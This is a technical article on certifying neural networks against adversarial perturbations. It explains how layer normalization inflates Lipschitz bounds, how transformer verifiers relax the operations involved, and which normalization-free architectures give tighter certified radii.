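| 1 | 0.02 | 0.499 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.497 | 2.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.488 | 2.05 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.452 | 2.21 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 5.84 | 0.289 | 3.46 | 20.2 |
| 6 | 40.3 | 0 | 316 | 55.4 |

At the sixth layer, the bound reaches 55.4, which is $2\sqrt d$. This limit holds for any two inputs, so it is uninformative for this one. Each pair of layers multiplies the bound by about 4, so an input perturbation four times smaller delays the failure by roughly one layer. The certified radius therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, but far more slowly than with the global constant, which would give a factor of 632 per pair of layers.

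Attention makes a transformer even harder to certify, because it multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and the slope of a product grows with the size of its factors. Layer normalization helps by limiting the length of the vectors that enter attention. Even so, most transformer verifiers use linear relaxation instead of multiplying Lipschitz constants.

### How verifiers relax the division

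In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first verification method for transformers. The method splits layer normalization into simple steps. The first step, subtracting the mean, is linear. The method then bounds the square of each centred feature, the square root of the variance plus epsilon, the reciprocal of that root, and the product of the reciprocal and the centred feature.

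| Operation | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | a tangent, or 0 if the range of $x$ contains 0 | the line through the endpoints |
| $\sqrt x$ | the line through the endpoints | the tangent at the midpoint |
| $1/x$ for positive $x$ | the tangent at the midpoint | the line through the endpoints |
| $xy$ | $l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y$ | $u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y$ |

Here $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds the verifier has already established for a variable. The bounds on the product come from multiplying two differences that cannot be negative. For example, $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$ rearranges to the lower bound.

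The lower bound on the square must not be negative, because the method later takes a square root. For a range $[l,u]$ of positive numbers, this requires a tangent point no larger than $2l$. The paper's appendix derives this condition but then takes the maximum of $2l$ and the midpoint when it should take the minimum. On the range from 1 to 5, the maximum is 3, and the tangent at 3 equals −3 at $x=1$.

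The relaxation becomes loose when the range of a centred feature includes zero, because the lower bound on its square is then zero. Shi and colleagues explain that larger perturbations make this happen for many features. The lower bound on the standard deviation then becomes small, and the upper bound on the output becomes large.

The earlier example shows how loose the relaxation can be. Suppose half of the 768 centred features are 0.5 and the others are −0.5. For a perturbation of length 0.25, the relaxation proves that the variance stays above 0.24, which is almost exact. At length 0.5, any single feature could reach zero, so the relaxed lower bounds on every square and on the variance are zero. But no single perturbation of that length can bring all the features to zero at once. The true variance stays above 0.23, and the reciprocal of the standard deviation stays below 2.1, while the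 relaxation allows it to reach 316.

A verifier could avoid this loop by also computing $\sigma_0-r/\sqrt d$, where $r$ bounds the Euclidean length of the perturbation at that layer, and keeping the larger of the two lower bounds. The bound $r$ is easiest to get at the start of BERT-style transformers, because they apply layer normalization directly after the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. If the certificate covers a Euclidean ball around a word's vector, $r$ is the radius of that ball.

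When the variance could reach zero, a weaker bound still holds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that none of the $d$ normalized features $z_k$ can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value, whatever the input. The features sum to zero, so the other $d-1$ sum to $-z_k$ and their squares sum to at least $z_k^2/(d-1)$. All $d$ squares sum to at most $d$, which gives $z_k^2\le d-1$. Epsilon only shrinks the normalized features, so the bound holds with it too. For 768 features the limit is 27.7, which keeps later bounds finite but is usually too loose to certify a decision.

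### What removing the division changed

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalization. Their layer subtracts the mean and applies the gain and shift, so it is affine and needs no relaxation. They trained these networks from scratch to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The networks had up to three layers and hidden sizes of 256 in attention and 512 in the feedforward layers.

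They also compared the modified layer with standard layer normalization. The radii below are Euclidean and are for perturbations of one word's vector. They are averaged over word positions in ten correctly classified test examples. The word distance is the distance from the original word's vector to that of the closest vocabulary word that changes the answer.

| Data and depth | Division | Accuracy | Certified radius | Word distance | Radius as share of distance |
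|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | kept | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| Yelp, 1 layer | removed | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | kept | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | removed | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| SST, 1 layer | kept | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
| SST, 1 layer | removed | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.66 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | kept | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.017% |
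| SST, 2 layers | removed | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.63 | 50% |

Removing the division lowered accuracy on Yelp by at most half a percentage point and raised it slightly on SST. Networks without any normalization had similar accuracies and certified radii. These are small networks on two-class tasks, so the result may not hold for deep transformers, which often need normalization to train.

The certified radii alone understate the effect. Word distances are about 15 to 25 times as large in the networks that kept the division, probably because layer normalization after the embedding cancels most of the vectors' scale. Relative to the word distance, the certified radius on one-layer Yelp networks was about 370 times larger without the division. Some of that gap may reflect real sensitivity, because a smaller perturbation that matches no word might also change the answer, and the comparison would not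 detect it.

The radii also fell with depth without the division. On Yelp, the average radius fell from 0.483 with one layer to 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three. Interval bound propagation gave far smaller average radii on the same networks, at 0.00031, $2.2\times10^{-7}$ and $7.1\times10^{-10}$. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because the methods of the time could not verify them tightly.

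### Later verifiers

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) replaced linear bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of vectors as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables. Features that share a noise variable vary together, so the method retains relationships between features that separate intervals lose. The paper's verifier, DeepT, certified average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. It also certified transformers against attacks that could replace every word of a long sequence with a synonym.

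Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied certification to images in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, splits the range of an intermediate value in two, bounds each part and certifies the decision if every part passes. They trained small vision transformers on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 and let each pixel value change by up to 1/255. The test set excluded images that basic linear relaxation could already certify and images that an attack had fooled. GenBaB had up to 300 seconds for each remaining image.

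| Layers and attention heads | Images tested | DeepT | Linear relaxation, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting certified most of the remaining images, but splitting operations other than ReLUs added only one or two per network. The paper lists squares and square roots among these networks' operations. Softmax needs neither, which suggests that the networks compute a standard deviation, but this does not establish which normalization layer they use. The experiment also does not measure the effect of the division separately.

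Splitting is unlikely to improve the variance bound in a wide layer. When the range of every centred feature contains zero, splitting one of those ranges leaves a part that still contains zero. The lower bound on the variance is still zero in that part, and certification must succeed on both parts.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still verified transformers without the division by the standard deviation, using what they call "normalization without variance calculation". They tested networks with one to six layers and a hidden size of 512. The networks reached accuracies of 82.3% to 83.2% on SST and 91.2% to 91.4% on Yelp. The method improves the bounds on the products in attention. Every product has two valid upper planes, and any weighted average of the two is also valid, so the method searches for the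 weights that give the best final bound. GenBaB uses the same kind of average.

Liu and colleagues compared their certified radii with those from the 2020 method, for perturbations of one word measured in the 1-norm. With one layer the two methods performed about equally, but with six layers the new radii were up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, they were up to about 2.7 times as large. The same averaging could tighten the bounds for the last step of layer normalization, which is also a product, but it would not raise the lower bound on the variance.

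*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies a transformer that keeps both softmax and layer normalization. It studies edits meant to remove one of a model's skills or preserve another, and uses auto_LiRPA to prove that such an edit has the intended effect throughout a ball of inputs. The bounds are sound, so every certified claim is true, but some true claims may go uncertified. To estimate how much the bounds miss, the paper attacks the model. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack, and no certified radius in the paper exceeded that size. Standard layer normalization therefore does not prevent valid certificates, but it is difficult to obtain radii large enough to be useful.

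### A procedure for one input

An auditor can apply the local bound layer by layer and find where it fails:

1. Run the network on the original input. At every normalization layer, record epsilon, the gains and the standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of each token's features.
2. Choose an input perturbation of length $r_0$ and carry the bound forward. An affine layer multiplies it by a proven upper bound on the layer's spectral norm. In a residual block, the change in the output is at most the sum of the changes in the shortcut and the branch.
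3. For attention, use a linear-relaxation verifier. If it proves that feature $i$ stays within $u_i$ of its original value, the perturbation leaving the layer has length at most $\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}$.
4. At each normalization layer, compute $\sigma_0-r/\sqrt d$ for every token, then bound the change in the output by the smallest of $L(r)\,r$, $2r/s_0$ and $2\sqrt d$, multiplied by the largest absolute gain. Combine the tokens by taking the square root of the sum of their squared bounds.
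5. Mark the first layer at which $r\ge\sqrt d\,\sigma_0$ for some token, since its variance could vanish there. Also mark the first layer at which the limit $2\sqrt d$ is the smallest bound for every token.
6. At the output, certify the decision if the margin exceeds $\sqrt2$ times the bound on the change in the scores. Repeat with other values of $r_0$ to find the largest one that passes.
7. Attack the network to find a perturbation that changes the decision. If one succeeds within the certified radius, the calculation contains an error.

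After the first mark in step 5, the bound $2r/s_0$ may still be small enough to continue. But once every token has reached $2\sqrt d$, the bound on that layer's output no longer depends on the size of the perturbation. If the network has no shortcuts around the layer, tightening the bounds for later layers is then unlikely to make certification succeed. The auditor has to reduce $r_0$ or find tighter bounds for the layers before that layer.

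## Building Lipschitz networks without variance normalization

Networks that never divide by a standard deviation avoid the large Lipschitz constants of batch and layer normalization. In normalization, subtracting the mean keeps the values near zero, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps their size steady from layer to layer. Subtracting the mean has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, so many Lipschitz networks keep it and drop the division. The weights, activation functions and residual connections must then control the size of the signal.

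### Centring over features and centring with stored means

Centring over the features subtracts each input's own mean. It is an orthogonal projection, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the computation is the same in training and at inference. However, it maps (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to the same output, so later layers receive identical values for both.

Centring with stored means subtracts a fixed number from each channel at inference, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs. An engineer can fold the stored means into the bias of the preceding affine layer.

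During training, this second method subtracts the mean of the current batch. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) proves that this step is also an orthogonal projection when the whole batch is treated as one input. The paper also bounds the Lipschitz constant of batch normalization with batch statistics by $2/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 632 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. The exact constant for unit gains is half that, because batch normalization in training mode applies the layer normalization formula to each feature's values across the batch.

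The French research project DEEL publishes deel-torchlip, a library of Lipschitz-constrained layers. The table of replacements in DEEL's *Example and usage* lists BatchCentering for batch normalization and LayerCentering for layer normalization. Neither replacement divides its input by anything, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

That value holds for the Euclidean norm. In the infinity-norm, centring over $D$ features has a Lipschitz constant of $2(D-1)/D$, which is close to 2 in a wide layer. For example, if four features change by (1, −1, −1, −1), their mean changes by −0.5 and the first centred feature changes by 1.5. Subtracting stored means has a constant of 1 in every norm.

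### CenterNorm and its extra factor

CenterNorm, which Qi and colleagues designed for their LipsFormer transformers, centres over the features and then applies a gain and a shift:

$$\mathrm{CN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{D}{D-1}\Big(I-\frac1D\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)x+\beta .$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes feature-by-feature multiplication. Centring reduces the direction of equal features to zero and leaves lengths unchanged in every direction orthogonal to it. Qi and colleagues describe the factor $D/(D-1)$ as a heuristic against the contraction that centring causes, but no factor can restore the lost direction, and this one stretches the orthogonal directions. With unit gains, the Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly $D/(D-1)$.

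Qi and colleagues give this value but treat it as 1 because $D$ is large. With 256 features, it is 1.004. The smallest CSwin-based LipsFormer has 25 blocks with two CenterNorm layers each. If all 50 layers had 256 features, the product of their constants would be 1.22. This hardly matters for stable training, but a certificate that omitted these constants would overstate the radius by 22%.

In *LIPSHIFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) use CenterNorm in a certified vision transformer. Their formula omits the factor $D/(D-1)$, so with unit gains the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, although their text still gives $D/(D-1)$ as the upper bound. In their experiments they use the largest absolute gain as the layer's constant. This bound is valid for the printed formula but slightly too low if the code keeps the factor, which an auditor should check.

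### BatchCentering in certified segmentation

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image and certify how many pixels' classes an attacker could change. They started from DeepLabV3, a convolutional architecture, and replaced its batch normalization with BatchCentering.

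Small activations can make a Lipschitz network unstable, so Massena and colleagues also adopted a scaling method from *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) that keeps the root mean square of the feature maps steady. They credit this method with letting them drop variance normalization.

Widening a layer can make its activations smaller. Suppose a layer preserves Euclidean length while turning 64 numbers into 256. The same length is spread over four times as many numbers, so their root mean square halves. Multiplying the output by 2 restores it. This raises the layer's Lipschitz constant to 2, but the factor is fixed and the same for every channel, so the bound can include it exactly.

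### Mean-shift normalization in infinity-distance networks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual weighted sum with a distance. Each neuron computes

$$u(z)=\|z-w\|_\infty+b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. By the triangle inequality, a neuron's output never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. The whole network therefore has a constant of at most 1 in the infinity-norm, and half the margin is a certified radius in that norm. The neuron is already nonlinear, so it needs no activation function.

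Each neuron outputs a distance, which is never negative, so the values drift upwards with depth. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of zeros, a neuron with $d$ inputs outputs about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ on average. Most layers in these networks receive 5,120 inputs, which gives an average output of about 4.1, and each further layer adds a similar amount.

Batch normalization would remove the drift, but its scaling would also change the Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting the mean, without scaling, was enough to help training. Their mean-shift normalization subtracts the batch mean in training and the running mean at inference, with no learned gain or shift. They apply it after every layer except the last and remove the neurons' biases in those layers because they are redundant.

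Deeper versions still reached lower accuracy on the training data than shallow ones, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the initialization. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, they set the weight connecting each output to its matching input to −10. For an input of (0.3, −0.5) and a weight vector of (−10, 0.7), the absolute differences are 10.3 and 1.2, and the neuron outputs the larger one, 10.3. If the inputs average zero over the data, the running mean is about 10, and subtracting it gives about 0.3, the original input value. Each added layer therefore starts by roughly copying its input, so the deeper network initially behaves like the shallow one.

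### One stored scale for all channels

Division need not produce extreme channels if every channel has the same divisor. Let $\hat s$ be one stored number, for example the square root of the average running variance over all channels. At inference the layer computes

$$y=\frac{x-\hat\mu}{\hat s},$$

and its constant is exactly $1/\hat s$.

Suppose two channels have variances of 1 and $10^{-4}$. Batch normalization with unit gains and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ multiplies them by 1.00 and 95.3, so its Lipschitz constant is 95.3. Dividing both channels by the shared scale of 0.707 instead multiplies each by 1.41, which lowers the constant to 1.41 and keeps the ratio of their standard deviations at 100 to 1.

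A shared scale also avoids the loss of tightness from bounding neighbouring layers separately, because the joint norm after a weight matrix $W$ is $\|W\|_2/\hat s$, the product of the separate constants. In a chain of affine layers with ReLU activations, the shared scale does not affect the certified radius if later biases are rescaled to match. Halving the output of one layer and the biases of all later layers halves every score, so it halves both the margin and the bound. The scale still matters during training, because it keeps values and gradients at a workable size.

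A drawback of omitting variance normalization is that weak channels are not amplified. If a weak channel carries useful information, the next layer needs large weights to recover it, and the constraint on that layer may be too tight to allow them. In a residual branch, the scale no longer cancels out, because it also changes how much the branch contributes relative to the shortcut.

The layer in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* also multiplies all channels by a common number, but only to cap the largest scale factor. Each channel keeps its own variance, as it does when Gouk and colleagues project the gains. When the cap was fixed at 1, models tended to diverge or failed to train from the start. The researchers concluded that training needs the scale that batch normalization provides. Another possible reason is that under a cap of 1, a single extreme channel shrinks all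 the others, which cannot happen when the channels share one scale.

### Layers that preserve the size of the signal

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1 but usually shrinks the signal. For a large square matrix with independent normal entries, the spectral norm is about twice the factor by which the matrix stretches a typical vector, so after the division a typical vector comes out about half as long. Ten such layers shrink it by a factor of about a thousand.

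An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector because all its singular values equal 1. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, a matrix with orthonormal columns does the same. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some directions, but orthonormal rows preserve length in the directions that remain.

The linear layer in DEEL's library reaches this state in two steps. Power iteration first scales the largest singular value to about 1, and the Björck iteration then raises the others. DEEL gives the iteration as

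$$W_{n+1}=(1+\beta)\,W_n-\beta\,W_nW_n^\top W_n,$$

with $\beta=0.5$ and 15 iterations by default. Each step turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $1.5\sigma-0.5\sigma^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.

If power iteration underestimates the norm, the scaled matrix still has a singular value slightly above 1, and the same formula corrects it. One Björck step turns 1.03 into 0.9986. Apart from rounding, a step maps any singular value between 0 and 2 to a value of magnitude at most 1. Very small singular values take more steps to approach 1. One that starts at 0.001 is only about 0.4 after 15 steps, so the layer can be used in a certificate but is not quite orthogonal.

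Convolutions are harder to constrain because each value of an image enters up to nine patches of a 3-by-3 filter. The library applies the same procedure to the matrix of filter weights, but even with orthonormal filters, the convolution can have a norm of up to 3. The library divides the output by a bound on this norm, which guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1 but may shrink the signal. For their segmentation networks, Massena and colleagues used a library in which the whole convolution is orthogonal, not only the matrix of filter weights.

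The activation function can also shorten a vector. ReLU turns (−3, −1) into (0, 0). MaxMin sorts each pair of features in descending order, so (−3, −1) becomes (−1, −3). It only reorders numbers, so it preserves length and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In deel-torchlip, the layer that sorts pairs is GroupSort2. The library's MaxMin layer instead turns each feature $x$ into $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$, which also preserves length but doubles the number of channels.

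Menon and colleagues replaced GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers, with MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. GELU has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.12, so 30 GELUs in sequence can multiply the product bound by about 30.

Some versions of pooling also preserve length. One outputs the Euclidean length of each block of values, so a block containing 3, 4, 0 and 0 becomes 5. Another moves each 2-by-2 block into four channels, which reduces the image's width and height without changing any of the values.

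In a network of square orthogonal layers and pair-sorting activations, the Jacobian is an orthogonal matrix wherever it exists. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, so the product bound is exact.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot enlarge its scores to suit the loss function. Massena and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before computing the training loss. They used a temperature of 20 for street scenes and 5 for their other two datasets. The temperature does not directly affect the certified radius, but it changes the network that training produces.

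### Residual connections with a known constant

A residual block that computes $x+f(x)$ can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even when the branch $f$ has a constant of 1. Massena and colleagues therefore divide the sum of $N$ parts by $N$. Where the network joins $N$ outputs into one longer vector, they divide by $\sqrt N$, because joining can increase the length by at most that factor.

Averaging guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can shrink the signal. If $x$ and $f(x)$ are equally long and perpendicular, their average is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt2$. After 20 such blocks, the signal is about a thousandth of its original length. Multiplying each block's output by a fixed $\sqrt2$ would restore the length, but it would also multiply the Lipschitz bound by about a thousand.

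Giving the shortcut more weight reduces this loss. If $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, the mixture $a\,x+(1-a)\,f(x)$ is also 1-Lipschitz for every $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a=0.95$ and perpendicular branches, 20 blocks shrink the signal only to about 37% of its length, but each branch contributes little. DEEL's LipResidual layer learns the factor that mixes the shortcut with a 1-Lipschitz branch.

Qi and colleagues leave the shortcut unchanged and multiply the residual branch by small learned weights $\alpha$, one per channel. If the branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the block's constant is at most $1+\max_i|\alpha_i|$. With $N$ blocks and every weight equal to $1/N$, the product of these bounds stays below $e\approx2.72$ at any depth. For 25 blocks this rule gives a weight of 0.04, but the best starting value in their experiments was 0.2, which gives a product bound of about 95. Training diverged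 when the weights started at 0.4.

Another block keeps the full shortcut and still has a constant of 1. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, describe it as

$$F(x)=x-\tau\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

The Jacobian is $I-\tau W^\top SW$ wherever it exists, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of $W^\top SW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The Jacobian is also symmetric, so its norm is at most 1.

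With a single feature, $W=1$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, the block computes $-|x|$, which preserves the input's length. The branch must use the same matrix twice, once transposed. An implementation also needs a proven upper bound on $\|W\|_2$, because an underestimate would allow too large a $\tau$.

### Normalization-free networks that carry no certificate

Several well-known architectures train without normalization but do not limit the network's Lipschitz constant. Fixup (2019) trains deep residual networks stably by rescaling a standard initialization and starting the last layer of each residual branch at zero. ReZero multiplies each residual branch by a learned number that starts at zero, and has been used to train transformers with 120 layers.

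At the start of training, a residual branch that outputs zero leaves the shortcut unchanged, so the residual part of the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. This initialization can also be used in certified networks, but it doesn't keep the constant at 1 as the weights grow, so training also has to constrain the weights and the multipliers.

NFNets (2021), a family of image classifiers, use a block of the form

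$$x+\alpha\,f(x/\beta),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number such as 0.2 and $\beta$ is the standard deviation that the designers expect at that depth. If the first block receives a variance of 1 and every branch preserves variance, each block adds $\alpha^2=0.04$. After five blocks the variance is 1.2, so $\beta$ is 1.095. This divisor is a shared scale that comes from a calculation instead of from data. The block's constant is at most $1+\alpha\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)/\beta$.

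NFNets also standardize the weights of each filter, which fixes the length of each weight row up to a learned gain. This does not fix the spectral norm, so a certified network still needs a bound on it. For example, a fully connected layer with 256 rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 1 if the rows are perpendicular and 16 if they are identical. The third technique, adaptive gradient clipping, limits each update in proportion to the size of the weights. It acts only during training, so a certified network can use it without any change to its bound.

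Dynamic Tanh (2025) replaces layer normalization in transformers with

$$y_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i,$$

where all features share one learned input scale $\alpha$. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else. The Jacobian is diagonal and largest when all inputs are zero, so the constant is exactly $|\alpha|\max_i|\gamma_i|$. For $\alpha=0.5$ and unit gains this is 0.5, compared with 316 for layer normalization at an epsilon of $10^{-5}$.

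Like layer normalization, Dynamic Tanh limits how large the outputs can be, but it needs no statistics. Its Lipschitz constant can be large after ordinary training, which limits neither $\alpha$ nor the gains. A certified network could project $\alpha$ and the gains after each step so that their product stays below a chosen limit. Tanh also compresses large values and the differences between them. At $\alpha x_i=3$ its slope is 0.01, so a network that relies on large features loses much of its signal.

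### Transformers without layer normalization

Removing layer normalization from a transformer also affects attention. Standard attention compares tokens by inner products, and Kim and colleagues proved that it has no finite Lipschitz constant when token vectors can be arbitrarily long. Layer normalization limits the length of these vectors but centring does not, so a transformer that only centres needs a different attention layer or another limit on vector length. Massena and colleagues left attention out of their segmentation networks for this reason.

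LipsFormer replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, inner-product attention with cosine attention, and plain shortcuts with weighted ones. At initialization, it also divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In tests without learning-rate warmup, the version with layer normalization did not converge and the version with inner-product attention diverged. The version with no normalization converged but was less accurate than the version with CenterNorm.

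Cosine attention brings division back. It divides each query, key and value vector by its own length, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root, much as RMS normalization does. If all weight matrices have norm 1 and the two scaling parameters of the attention layer are 1, the Euclidean bound that Qi and colleagues prove for $N$ tokens becomes

$$\frac{2N(N-1)+2(N-1)+2N}{\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

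With 49 tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, this is about 1.5 million. The theorem's bound for the whole network is $e^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest constant of any branch. Even with $\varepsilon=1$, $\kappa$ would be about 4,900, so the theorem cannot produce a useful certificate.

The guarantee also holds only at the start of training. Qi and colleagues point out that constraining certain scaling parameters would extend it. The weight matrices would need a constraint too, because initialization sets their norms only once. Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for stable training and did not issue certificates.

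LipShiFT, a network by Menon and colleagues, is designed for certification and does not use attention. It builds on ShiftViT, which exchanges information between neighbouring image positions by shifting some of the channels. This shift has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the vacated positions are filled with zeros. ShiftViT used group normalization with an epsilon of about $10^{-6}$, which allows a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 per layer when the gains are 1. Menon and colleagues found that this normalization made training under a Lipschitz constraint difficult, so they replaced it with CenterNorm.

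They also replaced the multilayer branches with linear residual convolutions, initialized the affine layers with orthogonal matrices, and trained with a loss that includes the network's Lipschitz bound. Unlike in LipsFormer, the bound therefore influences the weights throughout training.

LipShiFT uses dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and Menon and colleagues multiply the network's bound at inference by one minus the dropout rate. In common implementations, dropout does nothing at inference, so it does not make the deployed network less sensitive, and the multiplication needs separate justification. With a dropout rate of 0.1, it would make every certified radius 11% larger than the unmodified bound supports.

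In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization and limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. They also reweighted the residual branches, as Furuya and colleagues note, so that sensitivity does not build up with depth. Constrained weights and bounded inputs limit the length of every token vector, so attention can have a finite Lipschitz constant without a normalization layer before it.

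Furuya and colleagues' own transformer contains no normalization layer. Its feedforward blocks use the $\tau$ formula from the previous section, and its attention layer has a similar form. For a token $x$ and a set of context tokens $y$, the layer computes

$$x-\eta\sum_y p_y(x)\,Ay,$$

where the attention weights $p_y(x)$ are positive, sum to 1 and grow with the inner product of $x$ and $Ay$. The Jacobian with respect to $x$ is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay$ under these weights. No eigenvalue of $C$ exceeds the largest possible $\|Ay\|^2$. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by that number, the layer has a constant of at most 1 in $x$.

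This constant applies when one token changes and the context stays fixed. An attacker who alters a whole sequence also changes the context, and for such changes Furuya and colleagues prove only that the constant is finite and depends on the network's depth and the range of inputs. The limit on $\eta$ also requires a bound on token length at every layer. Furuya and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can approximate any function with the same two Lipschitz properties on a bounded set of inputs. They cite another 2026 design that uses a related construction to obtain a self-attention layer with a constant of 1.

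### Options compared

The constants below are for the Euclidean norm. The residual rows assume a branch with a constant of 1.

| Option | Lipschitz constant | Training and inference | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring over features | 1 | same computation | discards the mean of each input |
| CenterNorm | at most $\frac{D}{D-1}\max_i\lvert\gamma_i\rvert$; no $\frac{D}{D-1}$ in LipShiFT's formula | same computation | gains need a limit |
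| BatchCentering or mean-shift normalization | 1 | batch mean in training, stored mean at inference | does not control signal size |
| Shared stored scale | $1/\hat s$ | batch scale in training, stored scale at inference | weak channels stay weak |
| Orthogonal layers with MaxMin | 1 | same computation | extra computation in training; cannot amplify any feature |
| Averaged residual, $(x+f(x))/2$ | at most 1 | same computation | signal can shrink with depth |
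| Weighted residual, $x+\alpha\odot f(x)$ | at most $1+\max_i\lvert\alpha_i\rvert$ | same computation | bound grows with depth unless $\alpha$ is very small |
| Residual with a transposed matrix | at most 1 | same computation | branch must use one matrix twice |
| Dynamic Tanh | $\lvert\alpha\rvert\max_i\lvert\gamma_i\rvert$ | same computation | compresses large values; parameters need a limit |
| Fixup or NFNet design alone | no fixed limit | same layers; gradient clipping only in training | needs weight constraints for a useful certificate |

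## What certified networks lose when normalization is dropped

Certified networks without variance normalization classify fewer images correctly than ordinary networks, even when the images have not been adversarially perturbed. The lack of normalization may explain some of that shortfall. The rest comes from the Lipschitz constraint and from training for large margins.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

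Researchers usually report Euclidean certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. A perturbation of that length can change 1,296 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step each on the 256-level scale.

In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced LiResNet, a residual network without normalization layers. To their knowledge, it was the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet. The table combines their results with a comparison that Menon and colleagues published in March 2025. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

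| Data | Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BCOP | 2019 | 2 million | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 2021 | 27 million | 76.4% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 2023 | 49 million | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, generated images | 2023 | 49 million | 82.1% | 70.1% |
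| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet, generated images | 2024 | 49 million | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT, generated images | 2025 | 49 million | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 2023 | 86 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |

BCOP, SOC and SLL are layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction. CHORD LiResNet, a successor to LiResNet, had the highest certified accuracy in the 2025 comparison. For comparison, an ordinary batch-normalized ResNet-18 reached 94.77% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' experiments.

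The ImageNet result is weaker than it looks next to the others because the images are larger. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation of length 0.141 spread evenly over these values changes each by about 0.09 of an 8-bit step, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

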